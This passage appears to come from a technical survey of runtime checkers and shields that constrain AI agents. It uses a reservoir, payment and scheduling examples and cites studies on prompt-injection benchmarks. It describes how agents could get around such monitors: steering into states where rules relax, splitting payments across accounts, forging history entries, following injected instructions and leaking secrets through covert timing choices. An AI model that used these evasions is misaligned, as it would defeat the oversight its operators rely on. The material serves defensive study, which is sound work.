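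*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) drops the requirement that anyone verify the backup controller. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) The decision module checks the backup's commands while the system runs and stores sequences of commands that passed earlier. At the reservoir, for example, the AI might propose leaving the valve shut at level 4. The backup supplies a plan to follow that action by opening the valve three times and then holding it open. The checker confirms that this plan is safe for every possible inflow, lets the AI's action through and stores the plan. If the backup produces a bad plan an hour later, the checker rejects both that plan and the AI's new proposal, and carries out the first step of the stored plan. Each plan must end in a state that the system can hold indefinitely,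 because otherwise it would only postpone the problem.

The backup can therefore be wrong without causing harm, but the checking has to finish before the next decision. Checking is quick if the model is deterministic, because one simulation is enough. If the river's behavior is uncertain, the checker has to cover every state that could result. The architecture's designers applied it to a system with over a hundred variables and a neural network controller, which would have been impractical to verify in advance.

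Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the work. An operator could deploy the system for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The proof then needs to cover only that period, but the system has to be in a safe state when the period ends. If the rule for a one-hour deployment at the small reservoir is that no water may spill during the hour, the AI can finish at level 10 with the valve shut. The river keeps flowing after the AI is switched off, so the reservoir can spill then. A limited deployment therefore also needs a rule about its final state, which for the reservoir would again be to stay within the recoverable region.

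### When the region is wrong, too costly or empty

The recoverable region is only as accurate as the world model used to compute it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield wins whenever the environment does something the model excludes. This is reasonable when constructing a shield, because the construction can't account for behaviour the model rules out. But it means the shield's guarantee no longer applies after one hour with an inflow of 4 units, which the model excludes.

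Correcting the model to allow for inflows of 4 units would leave the recoverable region empty, because the valve releases at most 3. The water could rise by 1 unit every hour even with the valve fully open, so the procedure would delete all 44 states within 11 passes, and a checker based on the result could never certify any action. If inflows of 4 units happen only during rare snowmelt, the operator has to choose between a model that is sometimes false and one that leaves the checker unable to permit any action. No change to the checker would solve this problem, although a larger valve would.

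Planning for only a limited period helps here too. With inflows of up to 4 units, the reservoir can still go six hours without a spill if it starts at level 4 or below with the valve at 2 or 3. This is useful if a crew can arrive within that time to open a spillway.

Computing time is a separate obstacle. The procedure takes moments for one reservoir with 44 states, but ten such reservoirs along one river would have about 27 quadrillion combined states. Leaving out everything irrelevant to safety reduces the number, but somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. The worst case is harder still when the controller cannot see the full state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that finding a safe strategy is then EXPTIME-complete, which means the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In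 practice, their shields for small grid worlds took only minutes to compute.

Könighofer and colleagues check only the near future, while the agent is on its way to its next decision, instead of computing the whole region. In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, their checker could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, even in the worst case. In a similar earlier experiment, computing a complete shield in advance for only 10 steps took about six hours. But the checking time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and they acknowledge that an agent can still reach a state where every action is dangerous. This happens when the harm lies beyond the last step checked.

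A finite horizon makes sense here because the model is probabilistic. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1, even under the best strategy, so an unlimited horizon would often give every action the same worst possible score.

Nobody knows how to write down the full set of states for an AI agent that browses the web and writes software, let alone work backwards through that set.

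### When refusal is safe

PocketFlow's checker needs no recoverable region because its proof assumes that blocking an action is harmless. The theory of gates over sequences of actions makes the same assumption. It is reasonable for a request to read a file, at least if nothing urgent depends on the request.

In a physical system, doing nothing also has consequences. A single refusal is safe if every state that could follow it is recoverable. At the small reservoir, leaving the valve where it is meets this test in 34 of the 40 recoverable states. In the other six, including level 7 with the valve shut, the forbidden action is to leave the valve where it is, so a checker that refuses this action by doing nothing carries it out anyway.

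Repeated refusals are harder to make safe. A wrapped model can propose forbidden moves indefinitely, through malice or a fault. If the checker can only respond by leaving the valve alone, the system is safe forever only in the 11 states where the valve is already fully open. The fallback therefore has to be a strategy that can run the system by itself. Pausing is enough only if nothing else changes in the meantime. A traffic light controller can't halt at all. Bloem and colleagues observe that some earlier enforcement methods halted a program that was about to break a rule, but a shield for hardware has to produce an output at every step.

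Refusal can also become unsafe over time. In the reservoir's first month, the fallback might be to hand the valve to the duty engineer, who has operated it for twenty years. Five years later, the engineer may have retired, and the replacement may never have moved the valve by hand. Farmers downstream may have sold their pumps because the AI's releases were so regular. Switching off the AI would then cause harm that it would not have caused at the start, even though the valve and the river are the same. A world model that contains only water levels and valve positions leaves out the engineer and the farmers, so the checker would still treat the handover as safe.

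In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue against refusal by agents based on language models. If an AI stops steering a car that is approaching an obstacle at speed, the car hits the obstacle. In one of their tests, an AI shopping agent starts with a cart that exceeds the user's $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. If the agent refuses to act, the user pays for everything in the cart.

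Their system, ReGuard, learns both when to intervene and what to do instead. They measure a run by how close it ever comes to failure, using a margin that is negative once the failure has happened. The value of a state is the best margin that any strategy could achieve from there:

V(s) = max over strategies of (min over time of the margin)

States with a value of at least zero form the recoverable region. A table can't list a value for every state that text could describe, so Pandya and colleagues used trial and error in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate the values.

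In the driving test, the AI steers a simulated vehicle past obstacles by choosing actions from a text menu. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A comparison system with direct access to the true state succeeded in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent, so ReGuard came fairly close to what was achievable. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5 per cent. The shopping results were less impressive because GPT-4o, without any training for the task, matched ReGuard in keeping seven of eight carts within budget.

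A comparison by Pandya and colleagues shows the same one-hour problem as the reservoir example. They trained another monitor to recognise only whether the next action would cause a failure, and paired it with a recovery policy that, when driving all the time, did nearly as well as the comparison system. The combination hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor triggered the recovery policy when it was already too late to steer away.

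ReGuard has a weakness at the same boundary. Its monitor recognised as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery failed. In the other cases, it let the vehicle enter a state from which it wrongly predicted recovery. A learned estimate like this can't replace a proved region, particularly around a capable model that might search for states where the estimate is wrong. But black-box Simplex suggests that a learned policy could propose recovery plans, with a verified checker accepting only those that are safe according to the world model. This would still need a world model good enough to check the plans against.

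### Rules that relax when nothing satisfies them

Designers also have to decide what the checker should do if no action meets its rule. This should never happen if the recoverable region is correct and the system starts inside it, but it can happen if the checker doesn't look far enough ahead or its world model is wrong. Blocking every action is often worse than allowing one that breaks the rule, so many designs relax the rule in such states.

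The simplest way to handle a state where no action meets the rule is to allow whatever the wrapped model proposes. Suppose the one-hour checker at the small reservoir does this. If the valve is at 0 when the water is at level 8, the checker makes the model open it, since leaving it shut could cause an overflow. At level 9 or 10 no move meets the rule, so the model may keep the valve shut. A model scored on stored water therefore has a reason to get past level 8, which it can do by keeping the valve shut at level 7 until an hour with high inflow. At level 10 with the highest inflow, the reservoir would then spill 3 units every hour. If the checker instead required the least dangerous move, the valve would open step by step and the total spill would be 3 units.

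Könighofer and colleagues use a more careful rule that can create a similar incentive. Their checker permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action available, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. This rule always permits at least one action. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has no risk, the checker blocks every action that has any risk. If the safest action has a risk of 20 per cent, the checker permits actions with risks of up to 40 per cent. An AI might therefore make its surroundings more dangerous so that the checker permits an action it would otherwise block.

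Another version of the checker has a fixed limit on risk. If no action is below the limit, the checker permits only the safest one. This removes most of the AI's incentive to reach a bad state, because it gains no extra freedom there. It could still gain if the safest action there is one that it wanted and could not take elsewhere.

A checker can also rewrite a rule instead of relaxing it for one step. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) starts with a controller for a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, but it must stay off after methane appears because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

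The system built by Georgescu and colleagues checks for such broken assumptions. When it finds one, it weakens the assumption to fit what happened, then tests whether any strategy can still satisfy the rules. If none can, it weakens the rules as well and builds a new shield. In the mine, the new rule no longer requires pumping when methane is present. The researchers trained agents under the original assumption and then tested them in conditions that broke it. With a shield that let the agent's actions through whenever the rules conflicted, the agent met the specification in every training run but in none of the test runs. With the repairing shield, it met the specification in all training and test runs.

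The perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds because it measures compliance with the repaired rules. Those rules no longer require the pump to run while methane is present, so flooding during that time doesn't count as a failure. That is probably the right compromise here, since an explosion is worse. The system also writes each change in readable logic, so an engineer can object to it. But the method guarantees that the new rules are never stricter than the old ones, so a wrapped model that could cause an assumption to fail just once might permanently loosen the rules. The mine's AI can't produce methane, but an agent that operates a computer network can create many unusual conditions.

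A safer response to an impossible state is to take the choice away from the wrapped model. The fallback takes the least harmful action it can find and keeps control until a person has examined what happened. The operator loses the AI's services during that time, so anyone who can trigger such states can interrupt the service.

### Whether agents come to depend on the checker

A checker might also make dead ends more likely through its effect on training. An agent that never experiences the results of its mistakes may fail to learn that they are mistakes. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a version of this problem for shields that replace unsafe actions. Training can either penalise the agent for the unsafe proposal or credit the proposal with the reward the safe replacement earned. With the second method, unsafe proposals can become part of the best strategy, because the shield always corrects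 them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training with either method.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this in Snake. They trained one agent without a shield and three with different shields, two of which also penalised the agent for every blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield. The one trained without a shield won 870, while the others won between 698 and 776. With a shield, all four won between 906 and 925. The penalties helped somewhat, but the penalised agents still won fewer unshielded games than the agent trained without a shield. They may have found the penalties harder to learn from than an actual crash, because the penalised actions were ones that might lead to a collision several moves later.

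Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks and tested them with and without a run time assurance monitor. They found that agents "sometimes" become dependent on it. In one set of results for docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, agents succeeded in 92 per cent of tests with the monitor and 34 per cent without it. Penalising agents for the monitor's interventions during training narrowed this gap, but lowered their success to 73 per cent with the monitor, compared with 46 per cent without it. Agents that balanced a pendulum succeeded in every test, with or without the monitor. Agents with the same training set-up also differed depending on the random numbers used in training, so an operator can't assume that because one agent doesn't depend on the monitor, the next won't either.

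Carr and colleagues found a more encouraging result in six grid worlds where agents could see only part of their surroundings. Agents that never had a shield committed an average of 1,023 violations after learning. The average was 502 when the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, and 5 when they gradually applied it less often. Agents that kept the shield committed none.

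These results conflict less than they appear to. In Snake, an agent could learn to avoid collisions without help, so the shield mainly deprived it of useful experience. In the grid worlds, rewards were so rare that agents without a shield often failed to learn the task, and having a shield early in training kept agents alive long enough to find out what worked. Carr's agents also continued to learn after losing the shield, while the Snake agents went straight from full protection to none. Withdrawing the shield gradually seems to combine the benefits, but it lets the agent commit real violations during training (27 on the same measure), which is acceptable in a simulator but usually not at a dam.

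All three studies used small agents that learned a single task from scratch. A large language model that has never trained behind a checker cannot have become dependent on one in this way. It could become dependent if its operator later trained it on records from the checked system, especially if those records listed the results of the checker's corrections as the model's own. The operator would need to test such a model in simulation with the checker switched off before assuming that it could run the reservoir through an hour's outage of the checker.

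## Harmful plans built from permitted steps

Harm can occur even without a dead end, where the checker has no safe action to permit. Because the checker evaluates actions one at a time, each action can pass its check while the full sequence causes harm and breaks the rule that people intended.

Suppose the river below the dam runs past a village. The channel there carries away 3 units of water an hour and can hold another 10 before the houses flood. The reservoir is half full, the valve is fully open, and the checker permits releases of up to 6 units an hour. One hour at 6 units leaves 3 extra units in the channel, which does no harm. After four hours there are 12 extra units, and the village floods. The checker would have let the AI start closing the valve at any point.

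Three different mistakes can cause this:

- *The rule covers only single actions.* A limit of 6 units an hour puts no limit on four such hours in a row.
- *The checker forgets.* The rule may say "at most 20 units in any four hours", but the checker keeps no record of earlier releases, or loses it when it restarts.
- *Nobody counts the quantity that does the harm.* The checker may remember every release and enforce a daily total of 72 units, which is what the channel can carry away in a day. Four hours at 6 units use only 24 of them.

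To protect the village, the checker has to track the water standing in the channel. Each hour it adds the release to the total and subtracts 3, never going below zero. Since the valve closes by only one position an hour, the checker also has to plan ahead, as it did for the dam. Starting with an empty channel, it can leave the valve fully open for three hours, which puts 9 units in the channel. It then has to close the valve to its 4-unit position, which brings the channel to exactly 10. In a wet week the dam may need to release more water than is safe for the village, so the checker must keep the reservoir lower to satisfy both rules, which leaves the operator with less stored water.

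### What a checker with a memory can enforce

The basic limit on such checkers comes from work on ordinary software. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in one run, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on comparing several runs. It can't allow a violation that a later step might fix, because that step may never come. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that fits these limits is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce all of them, though. "The river level never exceeds 100" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because stopping the program doesn't stop the river from rising.

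A monitor with memory can still enforce rules that one without memory cannot. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor that looked at each message in isolation would have to permit all of them or none. A monitor with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", can enforce the rule exactly, however long the program runs. Basin et al. (2012) likewise classify access rules that depend on history as safety properties.

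*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, monitors that can not only stop a program but also hold an action back, release it later, or insert an action of their own. A monitor is *sound* if everything that reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and *transparent* if it preserves every run that already obeys the rule. By these two standards, edit automata can enforce every safety property and some policies that are not safety properties.

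Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks how much of this carries over to AI agents, whose actions often can't be undone. Ray's *gate* permits, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. The main theorem is that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell whether the history so far is still acceptable. The theorem assumes that at least one run obeys the rule, and that the gate gets correct answers to any factual questions the rule depends on, such as whether an email contains personal data.

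A gate that is both sound and transparent can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though, after any finite number of steps, the run could still have continued in a way that obeyed the rule. A transparent gate must permit each action in that run, because the run might still obey the rule. The gate therefore permits the entire run, which breaks the rule, so it isn't sound.

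Ray's example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate must permit or block the payment as soon as the agent proposes it. If it permits the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money will already have been sent. If it blocks the payment, it also interferes with agents that would have confirmed a moment later. Letting the gate substitute another action doesn't help.

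Adding a deadline doesn't solve this either. "Every payment gets a confirmation within a day" is a safety property, but a gate can't enforce it, because it can't make anyone confirm or stop the deadline from passing. (This is consistent with the theorem, because Ray's traces contain only actions that the gate can block.) An operator could instead require confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce, but this would also block payments that would have been confirmed afterwards. Paying into escrow would also work, because it makes the payment reversible again.

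### Choosing what to count

Another of Ray's rules limits how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. If the limit is 5,000, the checker keeps a running total for each recipient and date, and permits a transfer only if it would not push the total above 5,000. Five transfers of 900 bring the total to 4,500. The checker blocks a sixth because it would bring the total to 5,400. A checker that only limited each transfer to 1,000 would have permitted the sixth and any number of further transfers of 900.

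If one person controls ten of the recipients' accounts, five transfers of 900 to each account give that person 45,000. The checker permits all fifty transfers because no account's total exceeds 4,500. It counts every transfer, and the proof that it enforces its rule is still correct. But it adds up transfers by account rather than by owner, so it doesn't detect that one person has received the full 45,000.

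Counting something else moves the gap and changes which harmless payments the checker blocks:

| The limit of 5,000 a day applies to | What still gets through | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Each recipient | 45,000 to ten accounts with one owner | A single invoice for 6,000 |
| All recipients together | 5,000 every day, or 150,000 in 30 days | Wages of 2,500 for each of 20 employees |
| Each account owner | Payments to accounts with the wrong owner on record | Payments to accounts with no owner on record |

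The wages total 50,000, spread over many accounts that each receive less than the limit, so they look much like the theft to a checker that counts by recipient. Only information about who owns the accounts separates the two, and the checker has to get that information from outside and rely on it. Limits that depend on the date have a similar weakness, because an agent can send 5,000 just before midnight and another 5,000 just after.

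Counters can also fail when several requests arrive together. Suppose an agent has already sent a recipient 4,500 and then requests two more transfers of 400 at once. If the checker tests both before recording either, it calculates a total of 4,900 for each, but the recipient ends up with 5,300. *ToolFence* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, avoids this by checking a call and reserving its share of the budget in one indivisible step. The same problem arises on a larger scale if a company runs twenty copies of an agent and each copy has its own counter.

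The wrong actions can also use up a budget. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a budget limits how many calls an agent makes, but not which ones. In one of its examples, an outsider induces the agent to send a message that uses up the budget, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted.

Rules with counters are harder to analyse than to enforce. Someone writing rules might want to know whether they could ever block anything (the vacuous rule in the PocketFlow experiments could not). Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule set with two counters that can rise and fall without limit and be tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so someone could write rules that block an action exactly when a given program halts, and no general method can decide whether programs halt. A checker could still enforce these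 rules easily, since it only has to update the counters after each action.

Ray also identifies a class of rules for which the question always has a computable answer. In this class, counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and the counter for one recipient never affects another's. With a limit of 5,000, all totals above 5,000 are equivalent because the total can never come back down, which leaves a finite number of cases. Because recipients don't affect each other, it is enough to analyse one of them. Daily limits fit this class because each new date starts a new counter, although a trusted clock has to supply the date. Rules such as "authenticate before access" and "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" also fit.

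### Risk that adds up

Probabilistic checkers have to count risk in the same way. Suppose a checker permits any action with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a violation, and an agent takes 1,000 actions at that limit. If the actions are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Whether a real shield has this problem depends on what its threshold measures. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking it. Their shield permits the action if this risk is no greater than the threshold. This doesn't limit the risk over the whole run, because the agent doesn't have to behave as safely as possible afterwards. At the next step, the shield applies the same threshold again, without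 deducting the risk the agent has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a shield without memory ignores past risk, but uses one to keep the computation manageable.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shield permits each step of a plan whose overall risk exceeds the shield's threshold. An agent goes through three stages, and the last one carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of harm. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or a shortcut that adds a 10 per cent risk. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent. The shield permits the first shortcut because the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, if the agent chooses the safe action at the second stage. If the agent comes through unharmed, the second shortcut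 also has a risk of 19 per cent, so the shield permits it too. An agent that always takes both shortcuts has a 27.1 per cent risk of harm.

A simple fix is to set a risk limit for the whole run and divide it among the steps. *RECREG* proves that if the limits for the individual steps add up to at most ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the backup policy could meet the limit ε from the start. A 1 per cent limit divided equally among 1,000 steps allows a 0.001 per cent risk at each. If the run has no fixed end, the checker could allow 0.5 per cent at the first step, 0.25 per cent at the second and so on, but it would soon permit almost no risk. Unlike the 63 per cent calculation, this guarantee doesn't require the steps to be independent.

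Dividing the risk budget in advance wastes whatever the agent doesn't use. Heck and colleagues therefore define *incurred risk*, which counts only the risks the agent chooses to take. Each step adds the difference between the risk of the agent's choice and that of the safest choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. Their *optimistic shield* lets the agent take any action until the total exceeds the budget.

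Even this can't give a full guarantee. Suppose half of all springs are wet and half are dry, and in either kind the reservoir AI can make a gamble that is certain to cause a spill. Suppose also that the operator accepts a 50 per cent chance of a spill, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. An AI that gambles only in wet springs stays within the limit, as does one that gambles only in dry springs, but an AI that gambles in both always causes a spill.

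When the AI proposes the gamble in a wet spring, the checker has no information about what the AI would have done in a dry one. If the checker permits the gamble in both kinds of spring, it fails to keep the third AI within the limit. If it blocks the gamble in either kind, it interferes with an AI that was already within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some agents that already were. Their optimistic shield would permit both gambles. They also define a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. It guarantees the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.

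The checker can work better if the agent must commit beforehand to how much risk it will take in each possible outcome. In *ProSh* (2025), every state has a budget for the risk the agent may still take, and the budgets of the possible next states must average out to roughly the current one. Before the spring, the reservoir AI could put its whole budget into the wet case or the dry one, but not both. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also includes the remaining allowance in the state, and proves that every policy that acts on the current state and allowance is safe. Both methods depend on accurate risk estimates.

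### Checkers that follow an agent's history

A checker may need more than a list of earlier actions to judge an agent that reads documents and sends emails, because the danger can depend on which steps influenced which. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a checker that records these influences in a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and FORGE links two points whenever the earlier one may have affected the later one.

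In the main example given for FORGE, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside company. The document contains hidden instructions to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and then tries to send an email. Reading the document or sending an email is harmless on its own, but FORGE blocks this email because it goes outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted text and confidential data.

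The rule is written in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from existing ones. One rule marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, and another marks it as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. FORGE can follow an influence through any number of steps by applying the second rule repeatedly. Evaluating such rules on a finite record always ends with a definite answer.

FORGE can't detect which parts of the input a language model used, so it treats each output as depending on all of it. An unnecessary dependency can cause a false block, while a missing one can hide the influence that matters. FORGE's guarantee therefore depends on effect exclusivity and on the accuracy of the recorded facts.

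Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to divert agents from their users' tasks. Adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. It also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that focuses on the order of tool calls. Under one of its rules for a shop's customer service, the agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. Without the last condition, the agent could identify one customer and then open another's order. Agent-C translates its rules and the agent's history into logical formulas,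 and a solver determines whether the proposed call would break a rule. If so, Agent-C has the model generate a different call.

Agent-C can also query the shop's records directly. For example, a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, but the conversation may not include how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks this up before it permits the refund.

On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Agent-C raised the compliance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77.4 to 100 per cent. Compliance is perfect by design, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its formal rules. The share of tasks completed correctly also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. Most of the rules describe the proper way to do the job, so a blocked call often sends the agent back to a step it had skipped.

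### What recorded attacks leave out

Measuring how well rules about history detect harmful plans in general is harder, because most attack records omit the history these rules need. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed existing records through MonPoly, a program that checks events against rules in temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events and the time between them. Each of their five rules required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

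The rules were tested on records from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a chain of ordinary-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one. They flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC chains and 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs.

These figures provide little evidence about whether remembering earlier events helps a checker. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. A rule against payments without earlier approval therefore flags every payment, as a list of forbidden keywords would. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because a banking assistant's normal work includes making payments. Neither collection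 records the time of events, so the researchers couldn't use either to test a rule such as "an approval expires after 24 hours".

STAC's users do send several messages, but only 0.6 per cent of the chains contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, whose policies tell agents to ask before they change anything, and found an approval before the change in 52.5 per cent of the runs. The rules could have used those approvals, but τ-bench has no attacks to detect. A fair test would need a benchmark with both attacks and approvals.

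AgentDojo records some useful history, such as which accounts the user has dealt with before. Replacing the general payment rule with one that flagged only payments to unfamiliar recipients cut false alarms on the banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs. Detection fell less, from 79.2 to 70 per cent. The comparison covers only 25 harmless runs, but a larger set from other models showed the same kind of reduction.

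All these figures come from replayed records, so they don't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call and could have served as an early warning.

### Where the checker gets its facts

A checker cannot treat a history as evidence if the wrapped model, or anyone whose text the model reads, can write to it. Kekatos and colleagues found that false entries could defeat their checks for familiar recipients in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that those checks would otherwise have flagged. Their fix ties each fact to the lookup that produced it, so a recipient counts as familiar only if the account system or directory returned the name in response to a request the agent actually made. This stopped every evasion they tested, and the rules flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before.

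The weak and repaired checks gave identical results on records without false entries, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference between them. The repaired check still relies on the system that answers the lookup. If somebody has tampered with that system, its answers are no more reliable than the false entries.

*ToolFence* takes a similar approach to the details of a tool call. Its rules can specify which tool must supply a value, such as an account number. The monitor blocks the call if that tool hasn't run in the current session or if its output doesn't contain the value.

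*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle to a company's whole written policy. Its checker takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. If the model writes that the customer has confirmed a booking, the checker doesn't record the confirmation until the customer gives it.

A language model translates the written policy into formal rules, and ordinary software then checks them for defects. Of the proposed rules, 37 per cent for an airline and 13 per cent for a shop had to be repaired or rejected. One rule required the agent to authenticate the user before taking any action. This blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point.

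With the corrected rules in place, 2.6 per cent of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records broke the policy, down from 66.3 per cent. In the shop, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. The checker also blocked every payment to the attacker's account in 288 test runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. But in eight of those runs, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and paid somebody already in the user's payment history. The checker allowed these payments because the policy permits paying familiar recipients. To block them, the checker would need information about whom the user wanted to pay in that task, which a general policy doesn't contain.

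## Leaks that show only when runs are compared

Rules about payments and approvals concern one run at a time, so a checker with an accurate history of that run can enforce them. Some secrecy rules concern more than one run, because two runs can each be acceptable on their own while the difference between them reveals a secret.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheduling assistant as its example. A user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when the user is free or busy. The assistant reads a calendar that also shows why the user is busy. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. The assistant offers slot 10 if a certain busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it holds a confidential interview. Both offers are true and neither mentions the interview, but a colleague who knows this pattern can tell from the offer whether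 there is one.

The reservoir AI could do the same with its valve. Suppose it has read a confidential report on whether the dam needs repairs. On a day when either time is safe, it opens the valve at nine if the dam needs repairs and at ten if it doesn't. Anyone watching the river then knows what the report concluded.

### Covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone could run an untrusted program on private data without the program passing any of it to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves no evidence. The program might encode data in the bill for its services. It might also switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed.

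Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because it is supposed to carry information. He used the term *covert channel* only for things that are not meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *covert channel* more broadly, to include any unauthorised channel that lets two cooperating parties transfer information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. The choice of slot fits NIST's definition if the colleague and the assistant share a code. In Lampson's terms it is closer to the bill, since the email is supposed to show when the user is free.

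### Rules about sets of runs

The standard rule against such leaks is *noninterference*, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined for two groups of users. The first group does not interfere with the second if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes what the second group sees.

This is too strict for the scheduling assistant. If a manager books an interview, the slot becomes busy and the assistant stops offering it, so the booking affects what outsiders see. Pandey and colleagues therefore use a weaker rule, which lets the authorised part of the secret through. For any two runs t and t′:

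if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In this condition, low is the public input, such as the user's request, and hi is the sensitive context, here the full calendar. D picks out what the assistant may reveal about that context for the given purpose, here whether each slot is free. obs is what the assistant discloses, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient. So if two weeks have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both, which the assistant in the example fails to do.

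No single run can break this rule, because it compares runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such rules. An ordinary rule permits or forbids individual runs, while a *hyperproperty* permits or forbids whole systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. One of the paper's examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Another is the rule that a system storing a secret in several shares must never output all of them, even across different runs.

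A rule is a *k-safety* hyperproperty if at most k finite runs are always enough to prove a violation. The reservoir's limit of 100 units is 1-safety, because one run that overflows proves a violation. The scheduling rule is 2-safety.

Hyperproperties also complicate proofs that cover every possible AI. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. A second system always outputs the secret bit, so it leaks the secret even though the first system could have produced each of its outputs.

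The havoc oracle in Moon and Varshney's proof is like the first system, and a particular wrapped model may be like the second. Proving that the oracle's possible outputs don't depend on the secret therefore wouldn't show that the model's outputs don't. The scheduling rule avoids this problem because it compares pairs of runs, but the oracle breaks the rule, since it can offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in another. A proof that the rule holds could succeed only if the interface left the AI no choice.

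### Why a monitor of single runs detects nothing

The central argument of Pandey and colleagues is short:

1. Consider a system with only one possible run. The only comparison available is between that run and itself, and the two disclosures are equal. So every run, taken alone, satisfies the rule.
2. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag a run that satisfies the rule.
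3. It therefore can't flag any run.
4. So it detects no violation of the rule.

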